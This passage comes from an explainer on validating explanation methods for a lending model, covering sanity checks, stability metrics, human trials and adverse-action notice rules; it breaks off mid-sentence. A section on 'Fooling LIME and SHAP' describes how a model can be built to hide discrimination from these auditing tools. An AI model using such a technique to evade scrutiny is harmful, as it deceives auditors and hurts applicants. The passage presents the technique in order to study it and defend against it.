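However, the retrained model can make up for a blanked input by using a near-duplicate, just as the lender's model could use one utilisation input when the other was shuffled. The new model can also learn from the blanks themselves. If the explanations lead the test to blank missed payments mostly for risky applicants, the model can learn that a blank means high risk. Krishna and colleagues also object that people who need post hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model. A lender that rents its model from a vendor, for example, could not run this test.

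### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's output. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after:

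similarity = rank correlation between E(x, trained model) and E(x, randomised model)

E(x, model) is the explanation of case x, and a method fails if the similarity is close to 1. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that uses the gradients of a late layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals, produced almost the same maps throughout the test. Its maps resembled those of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any model.

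The results for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Someone judging the maps by eye could therefore have accepted an explanation of a network after randomisation had destroyed what it had learned.

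In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The lender can use this test on its default model, since boosted trees have no layers of weights to randomise. It should measure how similar the explanations from the real and shuffled-label models are over many applicants, rather than compare a few charts. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows SHAP charts for a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy and for the same classifier trained on random labels, and the two sets are hard to tell apart.

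Later work has shown limits to what the test can establish. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A pass shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. However, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that some methods that failed Adebayo's test had done well on other measures, so the test adds information that those measures lack. Researchers still use it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model.

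### Repeated runs and small changes

To measure how much a method such as LIME varies between runs, Nerini and colleagues explain the same case repeatedly and compare pairs of results:

stability = average over pairs of (1 − ‖a − b‖ / 2)

Here a and b are two sets of attributions, each scaled to length 1, and ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them. Suppose the applicant's three inputs get attributions of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03 in one run, and 0.07, 0.10 and 0.03 in the next. The pair gets a fairly high score of 0.83, even though the leading reason has changed from missed payments to debt.

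A method with no randomness scores 1.00 for stability, even if its explanations are inaccurate. In the graph benchmark, plain gradients scored 1.00 on every task, but their feature rankings for classifying connections had a pertinence of 0.51, about the same as guessing.

Small changes to the case need a separate measure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search the neighbourhood of a case x for the slightly altered case x′ that changes the explanation most for its distance:

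L(x) = maximum over nearby x′ of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Lower values mean more stable explanations. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring cases. In a test of plain gradients on an image model, a barely visible change to the image moved the predicted probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different explanation map.

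L(x) has no ideal value, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge, and it depends on how the inputs are scaled. If raising the applicant's debt ratio by one percentage point moves the attributions by 0.028, L is 0.34 when the lender divides debt ratios by a typical spread of 12 points, and 0.14 when it divides them by 5 points. The model itself may also be unstable. If one more percentage point on the debt ratio crosses a split in the trees and predicted risk jumps from 19% to 24%, a faithful explanation must change sharply too. The lender can avoid penalising explanations for such changes by comparing only cases with nearly equal predictions.

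### Agreement between methods

Many data scientists check one explanation method against another. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

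Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose LIME ranks the invented applicant's inputs D, M, U and SHAP ranks them M, D, U, with every input raising risk:

| Measure | What it counts | LIME against SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | Share of top inputs that both methods list | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | Share listed in the same position | 0.00 |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | Share listed with the same sign | 1.00 |
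| Signed rank agreement, top 2 | Share with the same position and sign | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation, all inputs | Spearman's correlation of the two rankings | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all inputs | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

Kendall's tau, another common measure, is the number of pairs of inputs that both methods rank in the same order minus the number they rank in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. It would also be 0.33 if LIME had swapped the bottom two inputs, a change that would matter much less to someone who wants the main reason. A report that says the methods "agree 67%" should therefore name the measure.

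Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models of tables, text and images. One model was a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same large patches as inputs.

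Another group of about 25 people was asked to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of their responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. The 2026 graph benchmark helps a little with this choice because it scores methods against the model's behaviour, but no method was best at everything.

Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is weak evidence of accuracy, because both query the model on altered inputs and can share the same errors. They can also disagree when both are right, because LIME's coefficient describes the slope of the model's output near the applicant, while SHAP's value describes a feature's share of the difference from a comparison group. The lender can often settle a conflict by working out which of the two it needs to know.

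### Models with known reasons

A validator can test explanation software on a model that people can already read, such as the lender's additive model, because the correct explanations can be calculated directly. The applicant with the 24% prediction got +0.80 points for missed payments, +0.30 for debt and +0.15 for card use. If the average points for these inputs are −0.10, +0.10 and +0.05, subtracting them gives the correct SHAP values of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10 in log-odds. Large errors in the software's values would suggest a wrong setting or too few samples.

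Two common measures compare the attributions a with the true values t:

distance = √Σ(aᵢ − tᵢ)²

cosine similarity = Σaᵢtᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σtᵢ²)

Cosine similarity, unlike distance, does not depend on the scale of the attributions, so an explanation that halves every contribution still gets a perfect score of 1.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) ran this kind of test on logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probability model. LIME was the most accurate by both measures but appeared to be the least stable, so a validator who tested only one of these properties could have accepted or rejected it depending on which one they tested. A method that succeeds on simple models may also fail on a model made of several hundred decision trees, where interactions between features are harder to explain.

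Validators can use two open-source toolkits, Quantus and OpenXAI, instead of programming these tests themselves. Quantus has a large collection of metrics, mainly for neural networks. OpenXAI combines metrics with ready-made models and datasets, including synthetic data for which the correct explanations are known.

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to compare explainability tools for lenders. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) examines, among other things, how well these tools generate individual disclosures of why a lender rejected applicants or charged them more. FinRegLab evaluated products from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, alongside several open-source tools. Its fact sheet, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, concludes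 generally that such tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent use. A lender would still have to test a product on its own model, because Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement between methods varied with the data and the type of model.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Better software cannot fix every failure. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

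Suppose a model's only input is an applicant's debt ratio. It predicts a 30% risk at a ratio of 45%, and its average prediction is 10%. A complete method must give debt an attribution of 0.20, the difference between the two, whether risk rises, falls or stays flat as the ratio moves away from 45%. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether slightly less debt would lower the predicted risk.

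Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose someone uses only the attributions to judge whether a model's output is rising or falling near a case. In the worst case, the chance of answering "rising" when it rises plus the chance of answering "falling" when it falls cannot exceed 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. The theorem requires a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, which includes neural networks but not linear models. Because the worst case might be rare in practice, the researchers also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, and the methods could fail there too. Running the model many times with different values of the input can work better, and the lender can easily do that.

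A 2026 theorem concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. By "complete" they mean that it ranks every input, with no ties. The core of the proof is short:

1. Two interchangeable inputs can lead one training run to a model that relies more on the first, and another run to a model that relies more on the second.
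2. A faithful ranking must follow each model, so it must change between runs.
3. A stable ranking must stay the same.
4. A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs first, so it will be wrong for one of the models.

They checked the proof by computer. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68%. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and each can come first in about half of 20 training runs. (They describe the 2022 theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

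Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report a tie when the data cannot separate two inputs. To decide this, they calculate

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models, and treat a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96. If the lender's 25 models give an average difference of 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.02, Z is 1.0, and the lender should report a tie.

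Averaging over the 25 models suits a general claim such as "income matters more than debt in our lending". It suits an individual refusal less well, because the lender used only one of the models to decline the applicant. That model has a definite SHAP ranking once the lender has fixed the settings, and an average that includes 24 models the lender never used could misdescribe the decision.

### Explanations that mislead

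The tests so far depend on the developer wanting the explanation to be right. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can hide discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP query a model on altered cases that often look unlike real people, so the developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not in the altered cases.

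They demonstrated this with models that decided purely by race or sex. On the COMPAS data, a harmless input replaced race as LIME's leading reason for every test case, and as SHAP's for 84%. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using both gives some protection. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. A simpler check, which doesn't depend on explanations, is to compare groups' approval rates in real records. The model still discriminates against real applicants, so the comparison can reveal this, provided the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to.

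Bordt and colleagues argue that the problem goes well beyond deliberate fraud. Developers debugging their own model want an accurate explanation, but a bank that refuses a loan has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and even the model, and every choice may be defensible. On one dataset, a linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. On a German credit dataset, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

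Bordt and colleagues then consider an outside examiner, who must be able to query the model to check an explanation. But an examiner with that access can test the model for discrimination directly, without relying on an explanation. They conclude that post hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in such disputes.

A lender can give up much of its freedom to choose between explanations by fixing the method, settings and comparison group before launch and having a validator approve them. Nobody can then pick a convenient explanation after a complaint. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with the source code could detect some manipulation, but they point out that the choice of model would still affect the explanations.

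Having many different counterfactuals also seems less damaging than having many different attributions, because all 100 counterfactuals can be true and anyone able to run the model can check them. The lender could still choose the counterfactual least likely to prompt a complaint, so it should state in its policy how it chooses.

The point about examiners is persuasive for regulators, and Bilodeau and colleagues, whose results support it, also favour querying the model directly. It is less helpful to an individual applicant, who cannot query the model and still needs to know what to correct or change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Bordt's argument as a limitation of explanation techniques, but they would still allow some complex models if firms add adequate safeguards.

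### Setting pass marks

Nerini and colleagues publish pass marks drawn from their benchmark, including at least 0.80 for stability and 0.6 for pertinence. These are conventions and may mean little elsewhere, as the invented applicant shows. The two LIME runs gave different leading reasons but still passed, with a stability score of 0.83. SHAP's order is the best possible, but it scores only 0.67 for pertinence. Removing missed payments is enough to change the decision, so the test stops after one step. Two of the six possible orders, including SHAP's, start with missed payments and therefore tie, and the formula counts ties as failures. With only two inputs, no ranking could score above 0.5 in a test that stopped after one step.

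The published guidelines tell users to reject explanations with a pertinence below 0.5. This is not entirely consistent with the same work's warning that ties can push a score below 0.5 when the explanation is no worse than random. The guidelines also recommend rechecking pertinence on 200 to 500 cases from an organisation's own data before production use.

A better pass mark is based on how people will use the explanation. The lender will tell applicants the main reason for a refusal, so its tier 1 criterion tests only the top-ranked input, which must pass in 95 of 100 sampled refusals. For stability, the lender could require the main reason to stay the same in 19 of 20 repeated runs.

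The sample needs to be large enough for the pass mark to separate more accurate methods from less accurate ones. A method that is right for 95% of all declines would fail the 95-out-of-100 test about 38% of the time by chance. If the lender checked 500 declines and required 465 successes (93%), that method would pass about 98% of the time, and one that is right for 90% would pass only about 1% of the time.

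The lender should also compare the explanation method's accuracy with that of a crude alternative. If missed payments are the main reason for 93% of declines, a method that always names them will be right 93% of the time without examining any applications. The validator should therefore check the explanation method separately on the other 7%, where always naming missed payments would be wrong. If most of its errors there involve two inputs with almost equal effects, the lender can name both as leading reasons instead of ranking them.

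## Testing whether people can use the explanations

An explanation can be faithful and stable without helping a loan officer spot a bad decision. To find out whether it helps, the lender has to give it to loan officers and record what they do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded tests use real people and real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients with an explanation in front of them.
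- Human-grounded tests use a simplified task, often with people who are not specialists.
- Functionally grounded tests involve no people and rely on a formal score, such as a measure of faithfulness.

The tests become cheaper but less relevant to the actual job from the first level to the third. Academic researchers often settle for the second level because doctors and underwriters are expensive to recruit. A lender already employs the people it needs for first-level tests, so it has less reason to settle for the second.

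### What to measure

One measure is whether people can predict the model's output from the explanation and the case. If the model's output is m and the person's guess is g, the simulation error is |m − g|. In a variant, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

Someone who can predict a model's outputs may still fail to notice when they are wrong, so a second measure is the share of wrong outputs that people catch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to an AI system. The tester also has to count how often people reject correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

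A third measure, weight of advice, shows how far a person moves towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's output − first estimate|

An officer who first puts an applicant's risk at 15%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 25% has moved 10 of the 15 percentage points towards the model's estimate, a weight of 0.67. Whether that shift is good depends on whether the model was right.

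The measure closest to what the organisation wants is the quality of people's final decisions, compared with and without the explanation. Both groups must see the model's prediction, or the benefit of the prediction will be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The prediction and heat map together raised accuracy by six percentage points, but the heat map added only 0.8 points to the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

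Testers should also record the time taken, though faster is not always better.

### Why reported trust is a poor measure

Asking people whether they trust a system is easier than running any of these tests, but trust is useful only when the model is right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, mentions studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust. A trust questionnaire would count this drop as a failure, although a hospital should want clinicians to be less trusting when the advice is wrong.

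People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income, along with either SHAP charts or the charts of an additive model. The exercise contained six common problems. For one, the researchers had replaced the age of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38, which produced a spike in the chart. Only four participants questioned it, and one who saw the spike decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

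Some of the 197 data scientists in a follow-up survey saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but rated it about as ready for deployment.

A later experiment suggests that ready-made charts can lead people to stop investigating too soon. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model and its data. Those without an explanation tool, who had to write or adapt code, took about 20 minutes and got 59% right. The four groups with tools took three to five minutes and got 41–44% right, close to the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. More accurate participants tended to be less confident in their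 answers.

Even when people like explanations, their decisions may not change. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but did not accept significantly more or fewer recommendations.

### Why a clear model can hide its mistakes

One might infer from Rudin's argument for interpretable models that people would catch more errors if they could see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression with either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its predictions.

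People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. They reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they did not follow its advice more closely than people with the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake.

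The formula probably distracted them from the apartment itself. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference almost disappeared. People with the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model. A warning that an application is unusual might therefore help the invented lender's officers more than another chart.

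### Why the results conflict

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer and book reviews or answer law-school admission questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that each could correct the other. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. On all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the answer and confidence. On beer reviews and admission questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

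Bansal and colleagues noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI working alone would have done better still. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it raises their score. A reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) supports this interpretation. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction improved people's accuracy by ten percentage points, compared with seven for highlighting random words.

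Larger collections of studies are no more encouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations across 370 measured effects. In the medical review, 13 studies measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Field experiments in lending have had better results. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators assessed loan applications alongside an algorithm, with limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those of either humans or the algorithm alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that showing the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm but made their overrides more selective.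 They tended to override it when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent. Wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in bad loans. In *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, evaluators reduced defaults below the machine-only rate only when they had both extensive information and explanations.

These evaluators had detailed files to compare with the explanation, which most online workers lack. But extra knowledge does not guarantee that people will benefit from an explanation. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes a hiring experiment with 752 people, in which some decisions involved a fact that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning, which a language model had written, made participants trust the AI more and use their own knowledge less. Readers may notice fewer problems in fluent prose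 than in a list of factors that conflicts with the file, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

Users' experience matters too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a tutoring study, found that explanations could help novices in particular. But in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), misleading advice easily swayed people from a correct first choice if they had no prior knowledge of AI. Both results make sense if novices rely on the system more.

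How people are paid can also determine whether they read the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. Participants overrode the AI more often when explanations revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A test that shows everyone the explanation would not detect this avoidance.

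### How much an explanation could improve decisions

An explanation may fail because people use it badly or because they had little left to gain. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by calculating the best achievable result before measuring the effect on people. They define three quantities:

- theoretic value = R(all information) − R(no information)
- human-complementary value = R(all information) − R(human decisions)
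- behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the average payoff to a decision-maker who has only the information in brackets and uses it perfectly. B is the average payoff that real people achieve. "Human decisions" means the choices people make without the explanation.

Suppose the invented lender earns $750 on a loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a 20% risk of default. It takes 100 past loans that it approved under an older, looser cutoff, 20 of which defaulted. Officers who don't know the outcomes decide which of these loans to approve.

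| Decision-maker | Loans approved | Defaults among them | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall default rate | 100 | 20 | $0 |
| Officers with the prediction | 55 | 5 | $22,500 |
| Officers with the prediction and explanation | 56 | 4 | $27,000 |
| Ideal use of the whole file | 60 | 3 | $33,750 |

The theoretic value is $33,750, or $337.50 per application. Officers earn $22,500 without an explanation, so an explanation could add at most $11,250. The explanation tested adds $4,500, or 40% of that. If officers had earned $33,000 without it, the lender could have skipped the experiment, because an explanation could have added at most $750.

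Every explanation method has the same upper limit on how much it can improve predictions of repayment. SHAP values and counterfactuals are calculated from the model and the applicant's details, so they would tell an ideal reasoner who already had those details nothing new about whether the applicant will repay. They can only help real people make better use of those details.

The estimated ceiling can be too high if every file is unique, because a computer can then match each file to its outcome and appear to make perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the result on cases they held back. Officers may also know things that are not in the file, such as how an applicant sounded on the phone. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that officers at a small-business lender added more profit to the AI's recommendations when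 decisions drew on more of this "soft" information. When officers have such information, the ideal decision-maker should get their decisions as an extra input.

The method shows that most of the explanations in Bansal's review-judging tasks contained almost no useful information that people had not already used. The explanations' failure to improve decisions in those tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether they would help in tasks where people have more to gain.

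### A test plan for the lending model

The invented lender's criterion for people is that 8 of 10 loan officers find the planted data errors with the explanations in hand. By itself, this can't show that the explanations helped, because the officers might have found the errors anyway. Before testing, the lender expands it into a randomised trial:

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | 60 loan officers who will use the model, assigned at random to three groups of 20 |
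| Cases | 50 real past applications with supporting documents, 10 of them altered to contain a data error that reverses the model's recommendation |
| Task | Accept the recommendation or refer the application to a colleague |
| Group A | Sees the predicted risk and the recommendation |
| Group B | Also sees the SHAP values and a counterfactual |
| Group C | Sees the same layout as group B, but with the explanation for another applicant who got the same recommendation |
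| Main outcome | Number of the 10 errors referred |
| Also recorded | Sound applications referred, time per case, and whether the officer opened the explanation |

One planted error might be a missing digit in an applicant's income, which turns a debt ratio of 45% into 450%, while the payslip in the file shows the true figure. Planted errors also give the test a correct answer, the model's recommendation on the unaltered record, even though nobody knows whether declined applicants would have repaid.

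The lender runs group A first. If those officers already catch nearly all the errors, the explanations have little room to help and the other groups can go back to work. Otherwise, the explanations pass if they meet all three conditions:

1. At least 16 of the 20 officers in group B catch 7 or more of the 10 errors.
2. Group B catches more errors on average than group A and more than group C, with a 95% confidence interval above zero for each difference.
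3. Group B refers no more than 4 of the 40 sound applications on average.

If officers' scores typically vary by about 2 errors within each group, the second condition requires a lead of about 1.3 errors. An explanation that truly helped officers catch 2 more errors than another group would pass that comparison almost 90% of the time, but only about 56% of the time with 10 officers per group.

A fifth of the test cases contain errors, far more than in ordinary work, so officers will probably be more alert than usual, and the results are likely to overstate how many errors they would normally catch. The comparison between groups is more reliable because all three see the same cases. If group B does better than group A but not group C, the officers may be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. In that case, the lender should redesign the screen before relying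 on officers to catch the model's mistakes.

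## Giving reasons to people affected by a decision

A loan officer can compare an explanation with the applicant's file, but the applicant usually gets only a letter. An assessment has to cover that letter too, because a lender can calculate accurate attributions and still send out the wrong reasons.

### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and gives people a right to know why a lender refused them. The rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau maintains. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. For consumer loans, most lenders must put a refusal in writing. They can state the reasons in that notice or offer them on request, in which case the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days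 to answer.

A lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your predicted risk was above 20%" would presumably not be enough either, even though it accurately describes the invented lender's rule.

The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds points that a validator can check:

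- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

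A lawful notice can be nearly useless to an applicant trying to spot mistakes. If the lender recorded a debt-to-income ratio of 45% as 450%, the applicant might learn only that "debt-to-income ratio" was a reason for the decision.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the invented lender's model passes an application but an officer declines it, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the model scored some of the same factors. If the model's result falls between a pass and a fail and the officer declines the application after further review, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review.

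The invented lender gets its missed-payment counts from a credit bureau, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. According to the Federal Reserve, the lender's notice must then include the bureau's contact details, a statement that the bureau did not make the decision, and notice of the right to a free copy of the report. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. According to the CFPB, disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, which requires the reasons for the lender's own decision. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant's rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it, so the lender needs to store the source of each input as well as its value.

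### Two ways to pick reasons from a score

A traditional credit scorecard gives each factor its own points. The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from such a score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed, or compared with all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

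The two comparisons can give different results. In the invented lender's additive model, more points mean higher risk. The table compares the applicant with the 24% prediction to invented averages for each comparison group.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
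| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Card utilisation | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

People who only just passed had also missed payments, so compared with them the applicant's main problem is debt, but compared with everyone it is missed payments. The commentary allows both methods, so two lenders with the same model and data could give this applicant different main reasons. A lender that compares applicants with people who only just passed must still choose which of those people to use, and in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation that choice often changed the main reason too.

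The boosted default model has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to use something like SHAP values. On the additive model, SHAP values calculated against all applicants equal the last column exactly. It is less clear whether an examiner would accept SHAP values from several hundred trees as "substantially similar", because nobody can run either of the listed methods on such a model for comparison.

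### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to ABA Banking Journal (2022), the bureau's position at the time was that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) concluded that a lender could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms when none of those reasons accurately described the decision. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* quotes the bureau's warning against reasons that are "overly broad, vague". Regulation B, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, describes the sample forms as illustrative and possibly unsuitable for some lenders.

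The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) cited a new policy of generally not issuing guidance and did not dispute what the documents said. The statute, the regulation and the commentary remain, and § 1002.9 contains no exception for models that a lender cannot explain. In August 2026 comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, restated the duty to give specific and accurate reasons and described the withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms as accurate (NCLC, 2026).

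### From attributions to a notice

Compared with all applicants, the applicant with a 30% predicted risk had SHAP values of 0.10 for missed payments, 0.07 for the debt-to-income ratio and 0.03 for card utilisation. Suppose a comparison with recently approved applicants, whose average risk is 6%, gives 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The order is the same, so the choice of comparison group does not affect the notice in this case.

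Before ranking the inputs, the lender has to decide which ones to group. It should keep the debt ratio and card utilisation separate. If it combined them into "level of debt", their total of 0.10 would tie with missed payments, and the applicant could not tell whether the problem was monthly repayments or card balances. But if the model had four near-identical measures of card utilisation, each with a value of 0.03, the lender should count them as one reason. Ranked separately, each would fall below the debt ratio, although together they would contribute 0.12, more than missed payments.

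The lender then needs a rule for how many reasons to give. Suppose it names the highest-ranked inputs until they account for at least 80% of the increase in risk, with a maximum of four. Missed payments account for 50% and the debt ratio for 35%, so this notice gives two reasons. To check that the rule hasn't left out a principal reason, the validator can replace one input at a time with other applicants' values. Replacing missed payments lowers the average prediction to 0.18, and replacing the debt ratio lowers it to 0.20, both low enough for approval. Replacing card utilisation lowers it only to 0.26, which is still too high for approval.

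Next, software converts each input into a reason code, a standard phrase that tells a person one of the main reasons for the decision.

| Input | Wording | Use only if |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | You missed [number] payments in the past 12 months. | The count is at least 1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Your monthly debt repayments are high compared with your income ([ratio]). | The ratio is above the average for approved applicants |
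| Card utilisation | Your card balances are high compared with your limits ([share]). | The share is above the average for approved applicants |

The last column catches errors that can occur even when the attribution is accurate. If the model has learned that people who never use their cards are riskier, card utilisation of 0% could raise a person's predicted risk. The standard phrase would then name the right input but give a false reason. The software should send such cases to a member of staff, who can write a reason such as "You have made little recent use of your credit cards".

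The figures also need checking against the applicant's documents. Here the payslip shows $4,000 a month and the credit report shows repayments of $1,800, which gives 45%. The reasons in the notice then read:

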